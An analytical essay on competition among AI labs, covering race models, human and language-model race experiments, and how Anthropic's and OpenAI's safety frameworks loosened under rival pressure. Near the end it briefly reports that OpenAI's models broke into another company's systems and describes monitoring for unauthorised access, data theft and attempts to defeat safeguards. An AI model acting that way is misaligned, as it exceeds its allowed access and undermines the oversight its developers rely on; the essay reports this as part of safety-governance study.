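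Under the same example's assumptions, regulation based on outside risk assessments could reduce the danger to around 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would achieve this reduction, and calculates from this how quickly safety research reduces danger. The estimated value of a month, and so the benefit of one lab's restraint, depends heavily on this calculation. No value of κ would make labs settle on the 50% research share that Gan assumes if such a pause left the danger above about 49%, or if takeoff lasted less than about 13 months.

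Each lab in the model also chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a real lab might do better to move quickly at first and slow down near the end. The AI Futures Project criticises constant limits on research because most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. A pause at the right moment could achieve more per month than Gan's test suggests. But real rivals, unlike labs with fixed plans, could see the pause and hurry to take advantage of it.

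The payoffs leave out revenue from customers during the takeoff period. A lab that spends less on research has more computing power to sell, but earns nothing extra for it in the model. In reality, the extra sales might reduce the loss from slowing down at first, but the lab could later lose customers as its rivals' models improved. The omission could therefore make the loss from slowing down look either too large or too small.

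### Is there a prize to win?

Some scholars doubt that being first is worth much. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. They write mainly about the United States and China, but their examples involve companies. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Competitors had learned where to direct their efforts simply by seeing that the approach worked.

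Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. They also think a large customer base is less of an advantage than it used to be, because labs now improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems in virtual environments, which requires less user data.

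Recent leads have been short. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that first place on a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

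In Gan's model, if the prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half and nothing else changes, racing labs spend 8.4% of their computing power on capability research and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Halving the advantage of a head start has nearly the same effect. If labs came to agree with these scholars, they would have much less reason to hurry, though they would still go faster than under a common rule. A smaller prize can also make slowing down alone less effective, because when the prize is worth less than three times *B*, a small reduction in one lab's speed leads its rivals to speed up.

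However, labs can race even when no winner would be permanent. With the baseline sensitivity, a four-month lead over two equally placed rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 40%, and the labs still race at full speed. In Choi and colleagues' example, a small advantage in market share was likewise enough to lead to early release.

The less dangerous AI is, the smaller the prize needed to keep labs racing. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, Gan's formula implies that labs would use half their computing power for capability research even if a one-year lead improved their odds by only about 12%. If the probability is below about 12%, the losses from waiting and the hazard externality would be enough to make labs use at least half with no prize at all, so removing the prize would do little to slow them.

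The short leads of the past two years may also be a poor guide to the takeoff period, when AI would speed up the research that produces its successors. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that this could in principle give one developer a lasting lead. They doubt it will, because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity, and think competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. If they are wrong, the advantage of being first could be largest during takeoff, which is also when one lab's decision to slow down matters most.

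## Could rivals hold each other to a slower pace without a regulator?

The labs in Gan's model choose their research plans once, so none can slow down on the condition that the others do too. Among real labs, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why coordination is hard. If no regulator or court enforces a deal, the only penalty for breaking it is how rivals respond.

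### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper from September, models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at a hazard rate λ. The firms cannot change *g*, so they decide how fast to go but not how much safety research to do.

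Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then rise with it at speed *g*. If they are already a little above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that has fallen behind races until it draws level, and the leader decides when to hold back to let the other firm catch up. The leader gives up its lead because its rival will also pace once they are level.

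Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at the smaller rate β as its rival's does. Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.3. If both race, their profits grow at 20% a year. If both pace, they grow at 10%. With a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold, the two plans are worth

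pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard, λ, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get from racing. That threshold is 0.1 here.

That comparison doesn't yet show that pacing would last, because labs in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual care but still cut corners. Whether pacing lasts depends on how much a firm gains by breaking away. In this model, its rival sees the move at once and can race too, so the firm never builds a lead and ends up with the payoff from joint racing. Once the hazard reaches the same cutoff of 0.1, pacing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25.

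| Hazard per year | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Plans that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| **0.15** | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| **0.30** | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing |

The payoffs are in years of current profit. In the top row, either firm can secure at least 6.7 by racing forever, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace is credible. The upper cutoff is higher than the lower one because a firm that drops to half speed alone loses 25 percentage points of growth, compared with 10 when its rival slows down too. Above a hazard of 0.25, a leader at the threshold would accept the 25-point loss for a short period of safety, so it would not stick to a plan to race in every situation.

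The middle row is like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a firm that has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the firm ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. By the same formulas, it ends up about 7% better off if the rival paces. The firm should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to pace.

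Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms begin late. In the first example, with a hazard of 0.15, two level firms already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, waiting would lose them too much growth and keep them in danger too long, so they keep racing. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.04 and 0.10, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth.

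Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle region, including at a hazard of 0.15 in the example, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The firms' payoffs count only lost profits, so rivals who cooperate perfectly could still accept a danger that the public would not.

### Progress behind closed doors

A lab can train a model and use it internally for months before anyone outside knows how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag, *L*, between internal progress and release. A firm that secretly goes to full speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. Both firms then race at the same speed, so the first firm keeps its lead.

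With a hazard of 0.15, keeping to the pace is worth 5. If the lag is one year, cheating is worth 4.6, and the threat of a race is enough to prevent it. If the lag is three years, cheating is worth 5.6 and the arrangement collapses. The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| **0.10** | None |
| **0.12** | 8 months |
| **0.15** | 22 months |
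| **0.20** | 4.6 years |
| **0.25 or more** | Any |

Nobody has measured these quantities for real labs. The lengths of the lags in calendar time depend on the invented rates, so if the same contest ran four times as fast, each lag would have to be a quarter as long. With any lag at all, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, at every level of hazard. When two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racing firm determines how far the frontier moves.

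The model also assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its release. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models still in development reflect the view that a system can be dangerous before then. If so, a firm that secretly advances exposes its rival to a hazard the rival cannot see. The cheating firm also faces that hazard, which gives it less reason to cheat.

Disclosure can therefore benefit a lab. A lab that lets rivals see its internal progress gives up the chance to cheat, but it also makes them more willing to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could provide this visibility by working inside the company.

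### When the danger drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the December 2025 model in which even an enormous danger fails to deter deployment, seems to rule out this kind of restraint. The game has two states and ends when one deploys AGI. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys first and nothing to the other, deploying subtracts 10 from the deployer's payoff, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from each state's payoff.

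The state that deploys first expects a payoff of 50 − 500 − 10, or −460, while the state that comes second expects −500. Going first is therefore better by 40, despite the large expected loss. If the catastrophe costs 10,000 instead, the payoffs are −4,960 and −5,000. The difference is still 40 because both states bear the same expected loss from the catastrophe.

A state prefers to go first once the prize is worth 20, but deployment is a good bet in itself only once the prize is worth 1,020. The paper calls the range between those values the suicide region. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger because it raises the upper limit but not the lower one.

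The comparison leaves out the case where neither state deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. In the preemption model, each state assumes its rival will accelerate whatever it does, so waiting does nothing to reduce the danger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that waits may lead its rival to wait too. If one state's restraint ensured the other's, the choice in the example would be between −460 and 0, and the size of the catastrophe would matter a great deal.

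*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* defends its assumption by arguing that the model describes a race already under way, not a decision about whether to start one. But labs that are already racing can still change speed in response to each other. The preemption model would fit them better if one release could settle the contest, because rivals would then have no later round in which to respond.

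The same paper identifies a danger in each side's confidence that its own AGI would be safer. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, going first also reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 1,000, or 100. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the catastrophe. Fear of disaster can therefore make two developers race harder if each believes it is the more careful one.

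### People in an artificial race

Whether people respond to rivals in the way these models suppose is partly an empirical question. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points for the round:

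| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

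These rules strongly reward a small lead. In a nine-round race against a player who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. From the second round on, participants in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, compared with 56% in each of the other two groups.

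The central findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their planned tests found nothing. The clearest finding is that a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next. Mutual restraint depends on this kind of response because it gives each player a reason not to cheat, but it can also spread unsafe behaviour from one player to the other.

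Fernández Domingos and Han also report that participants who lagged chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048). In the version that left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

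The experiment also did not directly test whether people show restraint when a disaster would harm everyone, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A rival's recklessness mattered to a player only as a threat to winning the prize. Every participant had a competitor, so the results do not show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but the pattern reversed when the prompt gave it a risk-loving character. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked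 out the current state of the game only 37% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the choices may reflect the wording of the prompt more than any strategy.

### What mutual restraint would require

Rivals can respond only to what they can see. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh compare immediate news of a rival's stop with news that arrives after a random delay. With immediate news, neither firm races past the point where a firm whose rival had already stopped would choose to stop, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If news travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

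Visibility works only if firms also have some trust in each other. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but suspect that their rival might race whatever happens. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, getting news of a rival's actions faster can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when news is faster still.

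Openness can also increase risk late in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that reliable monitoring eases competitive pressure early on, when a leader can see that nobody is close behind. But a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Detecting a breach helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for two countries that have agreed to pause. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader in secret. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, this catch-up time shrinks to 5.7 months after two years. It falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement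 to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start.

The figures are illustrative, but the problem could be worse for companies, which are often closer together than that. If the follower in Gan's example has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Close rivals can still sustain an agreement if a short lead isn't decisive, because a company then has time to recover if its rival cheats. The lead among today's labs changes hands quickly, which is some reason to think a short lead isn't decisive, at least until AI greatly speeds up its own development.

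Rivals also need to agree that the danger is high. In the first example, suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.15 and the other at 0.05. The less worried firm expects 6.7 from racing and 5 from pacing, so it races even if it can see everything its rival does and trusts that rival completely. When the two are level, the more worried firm cannot lower the risk by holding back alone. The less worried firm therefore sets the pace for both, and better monitoring would change that only if it also changed that firm's estimate of the danger.

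## Have companies weakened their written safety commitments because of competition?

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each rewritten their safety frameworks so that part of their own standard depends on what competitors do. Anthropic gives competition as a reason for its revision, but other pressures changed over the same period, so the cause is harder to establish than the change. Published frameworks are one of the few signs companies have of what their rivals will do, and companies need such signs if they hope to restrain one another.

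### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to hold back dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

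The first revisions mostly changed how Anthropic measured danger. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help would now trigger only further testing, rather than stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research.

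Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it weakened a written standard in the same month that the company first applied ASL-3 to a model.

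In a footnote to the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic also said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The earlier pledge therefore had an exception for competition, although Anthropic now describes it as having applied regardless of what other developers did.

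Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise with separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations. The two lists can differ widely. The entry on new biological and chemical weapons covers models that could help an expert-backed team cause a catastrophe far worse than Covid-19. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. Anthropic itself promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extend them to more kinds of request, and research the threat and share its findings with policymakers.

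Anthropic's old policy required stronger safeguards for a more dangerous model before the company could continue. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can continue with weaker safeguards than it recommends for everyone, but it has to explain why.

### What still binds the company

The policy is voluntary, so "binding" here means only that Anthropic has made a firm promise. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Version 3.0 contains promises of very different strength:

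| Part of version 3.0 | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Existing weapons safeguards** | To keep ASL-3 protections or better, without guaranteeing that they will defeat every attacker |
| **Risk Reports** | To publish one every three to six months |
| **Outside review** | To obtain it when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions |
| **Frontier Safety Roadmap** | To publish goals and grade its progress, without a firm promise to meet them |
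| **Industry recommendations** | To promote them, without a promise to follow them alone |
| **Delay** | To delay a highly capable model in two situations that depend on competitors |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must describe the danger that remains after safeguards and say whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic might argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If Anthropic has also judged the industry's overall risk to be high, it must use the report to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

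Several of the firm promises concern governance. Anthropic will let employees report breaches anonymously, give its regular staff the unredacted Risk Reports, and avoid contracts that stop people raising safety concerns. About once a year, it will pay an outside party to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

Anthropic describes the goals in the Roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. They include experimental research into much stronger security, complete records of critical AI development, and an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside bug bounty participants do. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. In April 2026, it reported meeting two goals, including the launch of the security research, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

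Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures that it lacks, but both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

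In a close race, one competitor with a comparable model and weak safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay, so the least careful frontier lab has the most influence over whether those promises apply. Both promises also require good evidence about rivals, which Anthropic expects it will often lack.

Readers disagreed about how much had changed. One commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier policy clearly read as unconditional and called the move to a conditional one "massive". The footnote about rivals makes the difference smaller, but Anthropic previously had to stop unless it invoked an exception, and now it can continue unless the conditions for a delay are met.

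Later versions added some oversight but did not restore the old default. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside review and gave it a say over the reviewers. Version 3.4 (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated the risk a model posed with safeguards in place as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Under the framework, the company could release a model only if that risk was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was High or lower.

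The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, kept only the High and Critical risk levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision focuses more sharply on the most important risks and strengthens the requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, accepts that the two lower levels may have had little practical effect, but argues that they helped people compare how dangerous different models were. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.

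Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objects that the framework generally does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The 2025 version added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a press report, attributes the clause to growing commercial pressure to deploy models quickly. To make such a change, OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its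 safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 for strictness and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. The clause could allow OpenAI to choose any level above 3 that passes the test of overall risk. It could therefore bring a careful lab's safeguards much closer to those of the least careful lab, though it could not lower the industry minimum below 3, because OpenAI must stay stricter than its rival.

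The test of overall risk may protect less than it seems to when several labs apply it separately. Suppose a rival's release has raised the annual chance of a disaster to 5%, and four other labs each loosen their safeguards and add half a percentage point. Each could call its own contribution small, but the total risk would rise to 7%.

OpenAI would also need to know a lot about the rival's safeguards. It said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If OpenAI applies the clause strictly, it should usually know too little to justify lowering its own standards. The danger is that under pressure it might accept weak evidence that a rival is careless.

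OpenAI's later documents also contain stricter requirements. On 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also made continuous monitoring compulsory whenever OpenAI's more capable models use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

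OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", since the company uses computing power for much else. It is still a substantial amount for a company to give up while rivals are close. OpenAI's immediate reason for doing so was evidence of danger from its own models. They had broken into another company's systems, and a new model appeared to be approaching the Critical level for cyberattack.

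OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework on 1 September, when it placed that model, Astra, at the Critical level. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its measures include isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. It also has a section on responding to and disclosing incidents. None of its headings mentions competitors, but that alone does not show that OpenAI has abandoned the 2025 clause.

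### How the other labs compare

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents, research and test results up to 3 June and sent each of the nine companies a survey, which five completed. Seven reviewers then graded each company from A to F in six areas and could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

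| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B− |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | C− |
| **Z.ai** | D | D− | D− |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | D− | D− |
| **xAI** | D | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | F | F |

Small changes in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute has also added two indicators since the winter, on military use and major incidents, so a company's grade could change even if it behaved the same way.

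The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed pledges to pause on their own as their models approached a danger limit. Some cited conditions that depend on competitors. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Google DeepMind strengthened some of its commitments and weakened others. It extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, but the institute urged it to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". It is unclear whether any body within Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Meta's framework is more detailed, but the institute still recommended adding measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance.

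xAI, which also published a fuller framework, is not on the list of companies that weakened a pause pledge. That says little about its safety floor, because a lab that never made a firm promise to pause has none to weaken.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build the safety controls they need. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given higher grades. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions because anyone can check it against the companies' documents, and Anthropic's documents clearly support it.

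### Was competition the cause?

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic attributes its new approach to a collective action problem. It warns that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training at Anthropic would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

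Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it relaxed its promise because it expected a conflict between stopping and keeping up. In the race models, too, a lab may change its behaviour just because it expects a rival to act.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives a fuller account and describes three problems, one of which is that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too simple to show that it was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

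Anthropic also had difficulty applying the threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

The second problem, according to Anthropic, was that governments moved slowly and prioritized economic growth and competitiveness in AI. The company had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act.

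The third was that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting models from theft. RAND judged that its highest level of security, designed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The difficulty of measuring danger is a good reason for Anthropic to replace fixed tests with broader arguments, but a poor reason to drop its promise to stop. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, and it could have kept doing so.

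Anthropic's second and third reasons partly explain why competition had become harder to resist. A future pause might have been very long because the safeguards were difficult. A company with no rivals and enough money could wait, but waiting becomes hard to accept when it means losing customers, investors or influence to someone else. Politics also matters largely because of competition, since a rule that applied to every lab would have removed much of the disadvantage of pausing.

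Some observers pointed to the Pentagon, rather than competition, as the reason for weaker commitments. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

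The evidence that the dispute influenced version 3.0 is weak, although the timing makes it reasonable to ask. The Pentagon's demands concerned what the military could do with Claude, whereas the new policy changed when Anthropic would delay a model. Anthropic also kept refusing to allow the disputed uses, which is hard to reconcile with rewriting its policy to please the government. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before version 3.0.

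Dated drafts and board records would help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic had settled the main changes before the dispute with the Pentagon became serious, the dispute could not have caused them. If the discussions were mostly about ambiguous test results and rarely about rivals, competition would look less important than the published policy suggests.

Anthropic's future behaviour would also help show why it dropped the old promise. If better tests made it clear when a model had crossed a threshold and Anthropic still declined to restore the promise, measurement could not have been the main obstacle. If every major competitor adopted strong safeguards and Anthropic still refused to delay a model that fell short of them, its appeal to collective action would look doubtful too. The most direct test would come if Anthropic had a clear lead, because it has promised to use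 one to delay a highly capable model if necessary.

A company's account of its own motives deserves some caution, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting it wanted the revenue. Both explanations could be true. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation and so were to blame for the race. If he is right, competition could still have caused the changes, but the companies would share responsibility for the competitive pressure.

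Competition is the best-supported explanation for the parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that depend on what rivals do. Neither company would need such conditions if it were concerned only with measuring danger. The evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta is weaker because the index does not attribute every weakened pledge to competitors.

### Has the industry floor risen anyway?

Anthropic's firm promise in September 2023 did not bind the labs that had no framework. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and others followed. The strictest promise has since become weaker, but several companies that had no written standard now have one.

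Some companies have also improved the safeguards they use. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, and that some other companies have introduced similar ones. These filters apply to models people are using now, whereas the promise Anthropic relaxed mattered most for future models whose safeguards nobody yet knew how to build. Protection against present dangers may therefore have increased while the commitment to stop for greater ones has weakened.

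Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require written safety standards, so these standards also depend less on a company's goodwill. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The document serves as OpenAI's official framework under California's law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the European code of practice.

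OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The company can rewrite those voluntary practices when a rival gets ahead, but it cannot drop its legal duties that way. Even a modest legal duty could raise the minimum standard for a lab that would otherwise publish nothing.

How much written frameworks raise safety standards depends on what they require companies to do. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A company that publishes a vague framework where it had none becomes easier to criticise, but it may still release the same model on the same day with the same safeguards.

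## What have companies done when safety measures delayed their models?

A company's conduct is better evidence of its minimum safety standards than its documents are. The most useful cases are those where a model was ready, or nearly ready, but safety work would delay its release. In 2025 and early 2026, critics accused OpenAI of rushing this work. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their training, and each held back models it could have sold.

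### Shorter tests and a disputed safeguard

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models before release from months to days. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, and one recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it still examined its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

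Both accounts could be true. An automated test can repeat in hours what people once did in weeks, but it mostly finds dangers that somebody has already thought of. A one-week schedule will tend to miss a problem that takes two months to notice. The report is good evidence that testing time fell, but much weaker evidence of how much protection was lost.

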